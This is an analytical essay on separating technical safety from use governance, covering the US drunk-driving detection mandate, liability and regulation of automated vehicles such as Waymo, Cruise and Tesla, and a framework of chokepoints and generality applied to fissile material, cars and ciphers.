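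### The mandate for every new American car

In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require all new passenger cars to have technology that can detect impaired drivers and "prevent or limit" their driving. In 2023 NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths, about 30 percent of all road deaths, in crashes where at least one driver was over the usual limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood.

The technology has to be passive, meaning the driver does nothing special to take the test. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), stresses that the technology is neither a breathalyser nor an interlock. One approach measures alcohol directly, with a sensor that samples the air near the driver or shines light into a fingertip. NHTSA and carmakers have worked together on such sensors since 2008. The other approach infers impairment from eye movements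 or from how the car drifts in its lane. This might catch drivers who have taken other drugs, but it could also fail to distinguish a drunk driver from a tired one.

The law gave NHTSA until 15 November 2024 to issue the final rule, with a possible extension of three years. The agency asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000, but it missed the deadline. NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), was also late. The law requires a report every year, and this one came fourteen months after the previous one. It gave no date for a rule and said that no car in production could passively detect a driver over the limit.

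NHTSA's main worry is the number of errors that impairment detectors would make. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, or about 622 million a day. Alcohol-impaired drivers make an estimated 127 million of those trips, or about 348,000 a day. That is about one trip in 1,800. The table shows what would happen each day if every car had a detector that was equally accurate for sober and impaired drivers.

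| Accuracy | Sober trips blocked | Impaired trips blocked | Share of blocked drivers who are sober |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.2 million | 344,000 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 622,000 | 348,000 | 64% |
| 99.99% | 62,000 | 348,000 | 15% |
| 99.999% | 6,200 | 348,000 | 2% |

At 99.9 percent accuracy, the detectors would wrongly block about 227 million trips a year, roughly one for every licensed driver. NHTSA gives a much lower figure, "millions to tens of millions" of errors, but doesn't explain it. The figure may be lower because a sensor would rarely detect alcohol in someone who had drunk none, so mistakes would be concentrated among people just under the limit. The estimate of impaired trips is also rough, because it depends on what drivers admit in surveys. But NHTSA knows of no technology that claims to come close to 99.9 percent, so wrongly blocked trips would remain a problem even if the table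 is too pessimistic.

The agency also needs a repeatable test, because a carmaker must be able to tell in advance whether its cars will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype that imitates the breath of a drunk person, but has no production cars with sensors to try it on. The agency must also decide what a car should do if it detects impairment during a trip, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

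In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Congressman Thomas Massie to cut off funding for the mandate, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). CBT News' *Controversial Kill Switch Mandate Lives On* reported that a bill to repeal the mandate was still in committee. On 24 October 2026 The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the mandate, reported that NHTSA had not yet formally proposed a rule. Such delays are common at the agency. By December 2024 it had completed only 38 of the 57 rules that Congress had ordered in three transport laws since 2012, according to a count cited in Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*.

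The mandate also departs from the 1966 division between federal rules for vehicles and state rules for drivers. Congress tied the blood-alcohol test to the federal figure of 0.08, but Utah's legal limit is 0.05, so a car that met the federal rule exactly could let someone drive illegally in Utah.

### Offenders or everyone

If only offenders must use an interlock, a far smaller share of its refusals are mistakes, even with the same sensor. Suppose convicted drivers try to drive drunk on one trip in fifty. In 50,000 trips, an interlock that is 99.9 percent accurate would block 999 drunk drivers and 49 sober ones. About one refusal in twenty would be a mistake, compared with nearly two in three if every car had the device.

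Virginia and Washington State passed laws in 2025 that apply the same idea to speeding by putting speed limiters in the cars of certain dangerous drivers. Virginia's law took effect in July 2026 and lets judges order a limiter for people convicted of extreme speeding. Washington's begins in 2029 and applies to people who want to drive again after a suspension for reckless driving or repeated speeding. For these drivers, the alternative to a limiter is often losing the right to drive altogether.

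A device required in every car has no such justification for each driver. Massie says the impaired-driving mandate would violate civil liberties, and carmakers worry that even occasional false readings would obstruct law-abiding people, according to Soha's *Công nghệ chống lái xe khi say rượu*, a Vietnamese article based on a report in Car and Driver. Nobody has a right to drive drunk, so the objection is serious only where it concerns sober people. Offenders get a court hearing before an interlock is installed, but a sober driver whose car won't start because of a false reading has no one to appeal to.

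The law does not give the police a button to shut down cars, or require a car to switch itself off on a motorway. Even The Blaze's columnist concedes this, though critics often call the technology a "kill switch". The privacy objection is harder to dismiss, because a camera that checks for drunkenness has to monitor sober drivers too. Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024) replies that such cameras work more like sensors and do not store images. That is how manufacturers generally build them now, but an insurer or a police force might later want the data. The European speed rules are more reassuring because they bar ISA from depending on facial recognition and from keeping records of individual speeding incidents beyond what the system or other vehicle rules need. NHTSA still lists privacy among the issues it has to settle.

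Emergencies are the best argument against controls that a driver can't override. Someone may need to escape a wildfire or take an injured child to hospital, and a false alarm could be fatal. An override solves this for speeding, since a driver who abuses it is at least sober. Washington's law lets drivers exceed the limit three times a month. An override works less well for alcohol, because a drunk driver can use it too. The words "prevent or limit" would let NHTSA choose something in between, such as allowing the car to move only slowly. With today's error rates, a warning or a slow-speed mode would be defensible in every new car, but preventing the car from starting is defensible only for people a court has already convicted.

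## Automated driving, where the vehicle becomes the driver

After 1966, American officials followed a rule of thumb that federal law governs the vehicle and state law governs the driver. NHTSA decides how well the brakes must work, and the states decide who may drive and when they have to stop. Speed limiters and alcohol interlocks strained this rule, but the car still had a human driver whom a court could fine.

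The rule no longer holds once software does the driving, because obeying a stop sign then depends on how the product is designed. In 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a test version of its driving software had a setting that let the car roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. A human driver who does this may get a ticket, but the ticket doesn't change how anyone else drives. Tesla had built the offence into its software, so any car with the setting switched on could do the same. The company removed the feature with a software update, and NHTSA listed the matter as a safety recall.

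### Who is responsible at each level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the software may steer and brake, but a person has to supervise it the whole time. At Level 3, the person can look away but must take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system needs no one to take over and brings the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong, but it drives only in certain areas or conditions. A Level 5 system has no such limits. SAE uses the term "automated driving system" for systems at Level 3 or above.

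The levels describe the role a manufacturer has designed for the human. Legislatures and courts, rather than the levels, decide who pays for a crash and who has committed an offence. The manufacturer chooses which level to claim. Tesla classes its Full Self-Driving software as Level 2, so the person in the driver's seat remains the driver even though the software can steer through a whole trip. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, claims Level 4, and its cars often have nobody in them.

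### The 2016 letter to Google

In November 2015 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, asked NHTSA how the federal standards applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Google wanted to leave these out because passengers might make the car less safe by overriding the software. But federal rules defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and no one in this car would fit that definition. Google suggested that NHTSA could ignore requirements that mention a driver, treat the software as the driver, or treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver.

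NHTSA (2016) replied the following February that it would treat the software as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

Treating the software as the driver did not bring Google's car into compliance with every rule. One rule requires the driver to have a certain view behind the car. This could now mean a view for the software, but the official test measures the view from the driver's eyes, and software has no eye position. NHTSA said it could not accept that the car complied until the agency wrote new tests. Other rules were worded too plainly to reinterpret. For example, the brakes had to work by a foot control, and the headlamp switch by a movement of the driver's hand or foot. Google would need a new rule or an exemption for these. NHTSA also limited its answer to the design Google had described and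 reserved the right to withdraw it.

The letter dealt only with vehicle equipment. It did not change the rules of the road, as IndustryWeek's *google car could be its own driver* noted, and it did not decide who should get the ticket if the software ran a red light.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocked her into the path of a driverless car and fled. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started its usual routine of pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries.

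Police had nobody in the Cruise car to question or charge, and the legal response came from agencies that deal with companies. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty because the company's first crash reports had left out the dragging. Cruise also paid $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to the state commission that regulates its passenger service.

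These fines total about $2.1 million, and all of them punished Cruise for what it told officials or failed to tell them. The driving itself led to the recall and the suspension. The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines because it took away the whole fleet's right to drive at once. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

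### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, opened a defect investigation in October after seeing a media report. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the investigation would examine how Waymo had designed the system to comply with school-bus laws and how well the system followed them, so a federal defect investigation now covered compliance with state traffic law.

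Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. After an August update changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, it sometimes classed the waiting Waymo as an obstruction to the school bus and drove it past the stop arm. Waymo's engineers had to decide in advance, for every car, whether staying stopped took priority over keeping out of the way, a judgment a human driver makes on the spot, and they ranked the two duties wrongly.

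The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It had finished updating the cars on 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the report, so the recall repaired nothing itself but created a public record of the fault and the promised remedy, which NHTSA could later check.

NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so 12 citations in those seven weeks works out to roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would take about ninety years to cover that distance. At that rate, a traffic court, which looks at one offence at a time, would have trouble spotting the problem, because the pattern appears only when someone adds up citations across the whole fleet. The rate doesn't show that Waymo's cars were better than people at stopping for school buses,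 since most violations never lead to a ticket and many drivers rarely meet a school bus.

The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district said Waymo had refused a request to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off buses. By late January 2026 the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). Texas law bars local governments from regulating automated vehicles, so officials in Austin could not order Waymo to keep its cars away.

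Texas treats the owner of a driving system as the operator for traffic offences, which gave the police someone to ticket. But the tickets were for $300 each, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Even if all 23 incidents had led to a ticket, Waymo would have owed $6,900.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that came upon a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on past the stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed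 the bus.

The software had stopped correctly, and a person then gave it bad information. Engineers could still treat this as a design fault, since they chose to let one remote answer override the camera data. Under state law, it could count as careless driving by someone a thousand miles away. People break this rule too, as the other five vehicles show, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do before deciding on the recall.

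In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have fixed the problem that remained after the first update. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy worked, and it marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

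NHTSA has also treated other driving errors as possible defects. In June 2026 it acknowledged a Waymo recall of up to 3,871 driving systems that might enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). In January of that year, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). This led to a federal defect investigation into whether the car drove carefully enough for a school street in the morning, a question the police would have asked about a human driver.

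### Tesla and the supervising driver

Tesla's customers still have a driver's duties. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving switched on, though investigators had not confirmed that the software was active. The highway patrol said that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility, as quoted in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

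NHTSA accepts this, yet it has investigated the software for breaking traffic law. In October 2025 it opened a case, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), that covered about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports involved cars that went through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light, at least sometimes after coming to a complete stop.

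The agency connected the two kinds of responsibility by asking whether the driver had a fair chance to intervene. Some drivers said the car gave no warning. If a car waits at a red light and then suddenly pulls away, even an attentive driver may not be able to stop it in time. The law can hold that driver responsible for the violation, and the car can still be defective because it made supervision too difficult. *Larsen v. General Motors* divided responsibility for injuries in a similar way, but there the driver and the manufacturer had done different things, whereas here they share a single act of driving.

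Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. A highway department would normally fix a dangerous junction with a better sign or signal, but Tesla could change how its customers' cars behaved there.

By December the number of complaints had risen to 62, and NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). In March the agency escalated a separate investigation, now covering 3.2 million cars, into how the software performs in glare and dust. This did not resolve the traffic violations case.

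Tesla has also begun to run robotaxis, which shifts more of the responsibility to the company. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether the cars speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles, four reports and no crashes. The evidence is thin, and the agency may reject the petition. Speeding past a school is an ordinary traffic offence, but this complaint went to the federal office that handles faulty airbags.

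### California, Britain and Germany

Until July 2026, police in California could pull over a driverless car but had nobody to ticket for a moving violation. A state law now lets them send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company has to pass the notice to the DMV, which can consider it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit. A notice carries no automatic fine, so its force depends on whether the company believes the DMV will act. Companies have reason to believe it will, because the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. Emergency services can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area.

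Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and changes the driver's legal position. Before a car can count as self-driving, a company must take responsibility for how it drives, as the "authorised self-driving entity". The car has to drive safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives but must still insure it, stay fit to drive and take over when the system gives enough warning. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. Hiding safety information from regulators can be a crime, which would have covered conduct like Cruise's. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027, so it is still untested.

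Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Its law requires a "technical supervisor", a qualified person who does not have to watch the car constantly but must be able to switch it off or approve a manoeuvre from a distance. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a fallen tree, it must stop safely and propose a way forward, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The car must not follow an instruction that would endanger people. Waymo's assistant in Michigan did a similar job without a legally defined role of this kind.

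| | Who answers for how the car drives | What a person still has to do | Main means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company with the permit | Police report violations to the company | The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit |
| Britain | The authorised self-driving entity | The user-in-charge takes over on request | Fines, or loss of authorisation |
| Germany | The manufacturer for the design; the owner for upkeep and insurance | The technical supervisor approves unusual manoeuvres and can switch the car off | Separate approvals for the vehicle and the area |

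The British scheme is the clearest about who is to blame. The German one better handles situations where obeying the rule exactly would leave a car stuck, though it needs enough trained supervisors. California's was the easiest to add to existing law, and it leaves the most to officials' discretion.

### Federal standards and preemption

No American federal standard sets how well an automated system must drive. Manufacturers certify that the car's equipment meets existing federal standards, and NHTSA collects crash reports and uses its authority over defects. NHTSA can use that authority only when a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, so it mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

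States have filled the gap with permits, but the 1966 vehicle Act limits their power to regulate. Once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not enforce a different one, a restriction known as preemption. Under the Act, meeting a federal standard also does not excuse a company from lawsuits, and the Supreme Court has had to reconcile the two provisions. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because the government had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a claim over a lap-only belt, because giving carmakers a choice of belt type had not been important to the government's aims.

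A future federal standard for automated driving would raise the same problem on a larger scale. If NHTSA set a test for how software responds to school buses, Texas could presumably still require every vehicle to stop for them. Texas would have a harder time requiring a stricter test before issuing a permit, because that would look like a competing vehicle standard.

Congress has tried to draw this line before. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles, while leaving them in charge of licensing, insurance and traffic law. The Senate never voted on its own version. In early 2026 House members took up a new bill that would require companies to set out evidence that their systems are safe. It would also let each manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year under an exemption from federal standards, instead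 of the current 2,500.

NHTSA has been revising its standards one at a time to remove the assumption of a human driver. It changed its crash-protection rules in 2022, and in 2025 it announced plans to revise those for gear displays, windscreen wipers and lights. Before all of these changes were complete, Tesla put a few Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. They have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Tesla certified that they met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply. Google had suggested that approach in 2015, but NHTSA chose a different one.

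### What is left of the division

There is a good case that the old division between regulating vehicles and regulating drivers has collapsed. Waymo designs the driving system, owns the cars and does the driving, so a rule for any one of these roles binds the same company. State and federal agencies have also taken on work that used to belong to each other. California's DMV, a state licensing office, was judging software when it suspended Cruise, and NHTSA, a federal product regulator, was judging driving when it questioned Waymo about school buses.

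The opposing view is that the states have lost only a human driver to regulate, and still make the important decisions about use. Texas decided that traffic must stop for a school bus, and NHTSA took that rule as given. States also decide which companies may operate and how much insurance they need. Britain already requires the insurer of a self-driving car to pay victims first and recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards, so an injured person need not prove what went wrong in the software. Minor offences also need not be treated as safety defects. Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with fines of about $65,000.

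Local control is the weakest part of this argument. Austin's schools could not keep Waymo away even during the hours when children were getting on and off buses. In August 2023, less than two months before the Cruise crash, the state commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services over the objections of San Francisco's officials.

On balance, automated driving has weakened the state's power to make traffic rules less than its separate means of enforcing them. At Level 2 the state can still punish a driver, although that becomes less fair as the software does more of the driving. At Level 4 it has to get the product changed or stop the company from using it, and it needs the company's data to do either. A police officer can see a driver pass a stopped school bus, but officials depend largely on the operator's records to learn how often a fleet does it. The Cruise case showed that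 an operator may leave the most serious part of an incident out of what it tells officials.

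## Chokepoints and generality as conditions for separation

When software replaced the driver, American states kept their traffic rules but lost much of their separate means of enforcing them. Export officials had similarly lost control of ciphers once people could copy them over the internet. Nuclear inspectors can still count uranium and plutonium. Two properties of a technology, its chokepoints and its generality, seem to explain much of this difference.

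Two conditions affect whether technical safety can be separated from use governance. The first is whether the technology has a chokepoint, meaning a scarce, observable input or a small group of suppliers that a use must go through. Officials can stop a forbidden use there, so engineers don't have to redesign the technology to prevent it. The second is generality, the range of uses that one unmodified artifact supports. If that range is small, engineers can define safe operation without choosing among users' purposes. For example, a nuclear reactor must not melt down, whether it supplies electricity to a steelworks or a hospital.

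### The parts of each condition

A chokepoint depends on five things. The input has to be scarce, or officials will have too much to watch. They also have to be able to see who holds it. Fewer suppliers are better, because any one of them can sell to a customer the others refuse. The input should be hard to copy, since a buyer who can copy it becomes another supplier. Substitutes should be expensive, or a refused customer will use one instead.

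In nuclear technology, the number of suppliers varies widely along the route to a bomb. In 2016, according to Acton, about 110 states could make some of the non-nuclear components in nuclear plants, but companies in only seven countries sold power reactors abroad. Fourteen states ran enrichment plants, but some lacked the designs for their equipment. Plants in France and the United States used centrifuges from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, under terms that kept the secret details from the operators. Export officials can therefore control complete centrifuges much more easily than the pressure sensors inside them, which other industries also buy.

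Generality has three parts: the range of uses, whether a harmful use requires modification (which takes time and may attract attention), and whether harmful and harmless uses depend on the same capability. Denaturing works for industrial alcohol because a solvent doesn't need to be safe to drink. Plutonium is harder to denature because the fission that runs a reactor also powers a bomb.

### Why inspectors may see too much

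In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe use two properties, distinguishability and integration, to explain why governments have agreed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. Their theory is about treaties, but it also explains why some uses are harder to police than others.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high if the military and civilian versions look different, come from different development programmes, appear in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It rises as people find more uses for the technology and each additional unit gets cheaper. Integration differs from generality, because a widely used technology may still do only one thing.

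If the civilian and military versions of a technology look alike, inspectors need to look closely. If the technology is also highly integrated, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. An inspector checking that a factory makes no armed drones could learn how the country builds its other drones, or which factories to bomb in a war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a building full of unrelated trade secrets.

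In symbols, suppose inspectors must see at least an amount *m*₁ to catch violations, and the inspected government will let them see at most *m*₂. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if:

m₁ ≤ m₂

Low distinguishability raises *m*₁, and high integration lowers *m*₂. If a technology has both, *m*₁ is likely to exceed *m*₂, and no level of inspection satisfies everyone. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

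### How they tested the theory

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform as high or low on distinguishability. They rated integration separately for military and civilian use. Because some technologies changed over time, they examined 29 episodes, checking whether governments had reached an agreement in each and, if so, how they monitored it. They judged support for their theory strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five.

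These results are weaker than they look, because the same researchers rated the technologies, the outcomes and the fit between them. For example, Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support, since vehicles fall in the dead zone and no treaty limits them. But in their case study they mention no government that wanted such a treaty. They rated early firearms as neutral because other factors had made arms control unattractive, and cars seem to deserve the same rating.

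The best evidence comes from negotiations between the same two governments over different technologies. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and space programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit their missiles.

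Better spy satellites could also explain that success. Vaynman and Volpe counter with a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence analysts emphasised how different the two kinds of Soviet rocket had become.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were using space for many purposes. They tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as a weapon. The Americans insisted that it was peaceful but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American systems.

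The first talks had already stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, even though the two governments signed a missile agreement that June. This weakens some historians' view that the talks failed because relations worsened after the invasion. Comparing the talks with the missile agreement holds the politics fairly constant, so it is more convincing evidence than the total of 23.

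Civilian nuclear plants are hard to distinguish from military ones, but they have few uses and are separate from other industries. Inspectors therefore need close access but learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military concern. Inspections also helped West Germany by showing the Soviets that it was not secretly building a bomb.

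### Applying the theory within a country

The theory concerns governments that can refuse each other's inspectors, so it needs some changes before it can explain domestic rules. A government can order its own companies to admit inspectors, but that power doesn't make what the inspectors see easier to interpret. After the First World War, the victors sent inspectors into German factories under a treaty Germany could not refuse, and the inspectors still had trouble telling a machine for making guns from one for making railway parts.

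When disclosure is domestic, citizens and companies worry more about privacy and trade secrets than about helping an enemy choose targets, and they can object through courts and elections. Drivers who dislike a camera watching their eyes for signs of drunkenness, for example, are objecting to disclosure.

Domestic rules can also tolerate more violations than treaties can. A treaty partner may fear that one successful violation will change the balance of power, while a city can survive thousands of speeding drivers. Finally, domestic rules need to distinguish permitted from forbidden use, rather than military from civilian use.

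Governments can sometimes make uses easier to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe, who expected AI to fall in the dead zone, later proposed that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI systems to carry recognisable features, such as watermarks or special hardware. The proposal appears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Number plates similarly let a police officer or a camera connect an offence with the car's owner.

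### Scoring the three technologies

The table rates whether each part of the two conditions favours a separation in which use governance works. "Fissile material" means plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The ratings for ciphers are for around 2000, when the United States relaxed its export rules. All the ratings are judgements based on the histories of the three technologies.

| Condition | Fissile material | Cars | Ciphers |
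|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Favourable: making it takes an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant. | Unfavourable: factories turn out cars by the million. | Unfavourable: a published cipher never runs out. |
| Observability | Mixed: inspectors can account for declared material but may miss a small hidden plant. | Favourable: people drive in public, in cars with number plates. | Unfavourable: an observer may see that a message is encrypted but not what it is for. |
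| Number of suppliers | Favourable: few states make it. | Mixed: regulators can supervise carmakers, but any owner can sell a used car. | Unfavourable: programmers in dozens of countries write encryption software. |
| Resistance to copying | Favourable: nobody can duplicate a kilogram of plutonium. | Favourable: building another car takes parts and a workshop. | Unfavourable: anyone can copy a program at almost no cost. |
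| Cost of substitutes | Favourable: uranium-233 also works in a bomb, but making it takes a reactor and chemical separation. | Unfavourable: a banned driver can borrow another car. | Unfavourable: a refused customer can download a free program. |
| Range of uses | Favourable: it has few uses besides reactor fuel and weapons. | Mixed: people make journeys for countless reasons, but nearly all of them involve driving on roads. | Unfavourable: a cipher can protect any message. |
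| Whether harm needs modification | Mixed: a bomb-maker must still build a weapon around it, but the hardest step is over. | Unfavourable: an ordinary car can speed as soon as it leaves the factory. | Unfavourable: criminals can use the same program as banks. |
| Whether harm uses the same capability | Unfavourable: fission powers both reactors and bombs. | Unfavourable: speed and weight make a car both useful and deadly. | Unfavourable: secrecy protects both a payment and a plot. |

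Adding up these ratings would be misleading, as it was with reactor designs, because one serious weakness can undo several strengths. For example, an input's scarcity doesn't help if nobody can see who has it.

The chokepoint ratings fit the histories of fissile material and ciphers well. Governments still directly control fissile material, which has the best chokepoint, while most control over the use of ciphers, which have no chokepoint, collapsed. This fit is weak evidence for the conditions because they were drawn from the histories of nuclear power, cars and cryptography.

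The generality ratings fit less well. Ciphers rate worst on all three parts, yet cryptographers easily defined a sound cipher as one whose messages nobody can read without the key, which is what both a bank and a drug cartel want from it. Engineers can therefore define safe function for a technology with countless uses, as long as all its users want it to do the same thing. Low generality makes such agreement more likely but isn't necessary. Generality seems to hinder use governance more, because officials looking at a general technology can't tell which use they are seeing.

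### Why cars are different

Cars have a poor chokepoint but tolerably good use governance, which relies on licensing drivers and being able to see how they drive. Licences are scarce only because the state restricts them, and an unlicensed person can still start a car. A licence is useful mainly because the state can revoke it. Police can see many offences from the roadside, identify the car and punish the driver.

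For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest managing how governments behave instead of limiting what they possess. They acknowledge the main drawback, that others can respond only after the damage is done.

Traffic law can accept that drawback because most offences are small and drivers repeat them. Suppose the police catch one speeding offence in a thousand. Someone who speeds once will almost certainly escape, but the chance that someone who speeds a thousand times gets at least one ticket is:

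1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent

A fine can deter a habitual speeder even if the police miss nearly every offence, but the same odds of being caught would not deter someone who plans a single catastrophic act. Governing conduct instead of an input works only if officials can see the conduct and trace it to someone who fears punishment, and if society can bear the harm from offences that officials don't prevent.

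### Stolen centrifuge designs

The spread of centrifuges counts against the claim that nuclear technology has a good chokepoint. Acton reports that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea enrich uranium with centrifuges based on technology illicitly acquired from Urenco, and that Brazil and India may do so too. That makes at least three, and possibly five, of the fourteen national enrichment programmes in 2016. Pakistan and North Korea went on to test nuclear weapons.

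The table rates the material, which nobody can copy. Centrifuge designs should be rated separately because they are information, which thieves can copy much as they copy a cipher. Anyone who steals a design still has to obtain components, build the machines and keep them running. Acton estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen information. This rules out terrorist groups and probably many governments, but not a determined state.

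Only a few states have exploited the theft in several decades, whereas strong ciphers spread worldwide within a few years, so the theft does not refute the account. But it weakens the claim that the chokepoint works on its own. Once the design is stolen, the remaining barrier is the difficulty of building and hiding a plant, and centrifuge plants can be small. Acton credits inspections with an important part in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading as fast as nuclear technology. That seems right, though alliances and the cost of a weapons programme must have helped.

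### Vehicles as weapons

Armies and rebel groups have turned ordinary vehicles into weapons for more than a century. Vaynman and Volpe describe British forces mounting machine guns on Ford Model Ts in the First World War. Since the late 1960s, fighters have done the same with four-wheel-drive pickup trucks, especially Toyotas. Once they remove or cover the gun, the truck looks like any other civilian pickup. An American contractor's military version costs about $300,000, while a Bradley armoured vehicle costs about $5 million.

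Attackers have also driven unmodified vehicles into crowds. In July 2016 a man in a rented lorry killed 86 people in Nice. He needed no scarce input. Both conditions for controlling his conduct were also missing, because punishment does little to deter someone who expects to die and the harm was too great to bear.

After vehicle attacks, governments put barriers around crowded places, which protected possible victims without changing the vehicle or screening every driver. They kept vehicle design separate from policing even though use governance had failed in these cases, probably because the attacks were rare and closing the roads to ordinary traffic would have been absurd. The two conditions, chokepoints and generality, therefore help predict whether use governance will work, but not whether a country will keep its institutions separate, since it may do so and accept the remaining harm.

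### The political explanation

Perhaps the lines between technical safety and use governance owe more to politics and industry than to technology. For decades, carmakers blamed drivers for crashes, and motorists' complaints led Congress to ban compulsory seat-belt interlocks. Software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad. The superpowers pressed other governments to renounce nuclear weapons while keeping their own.

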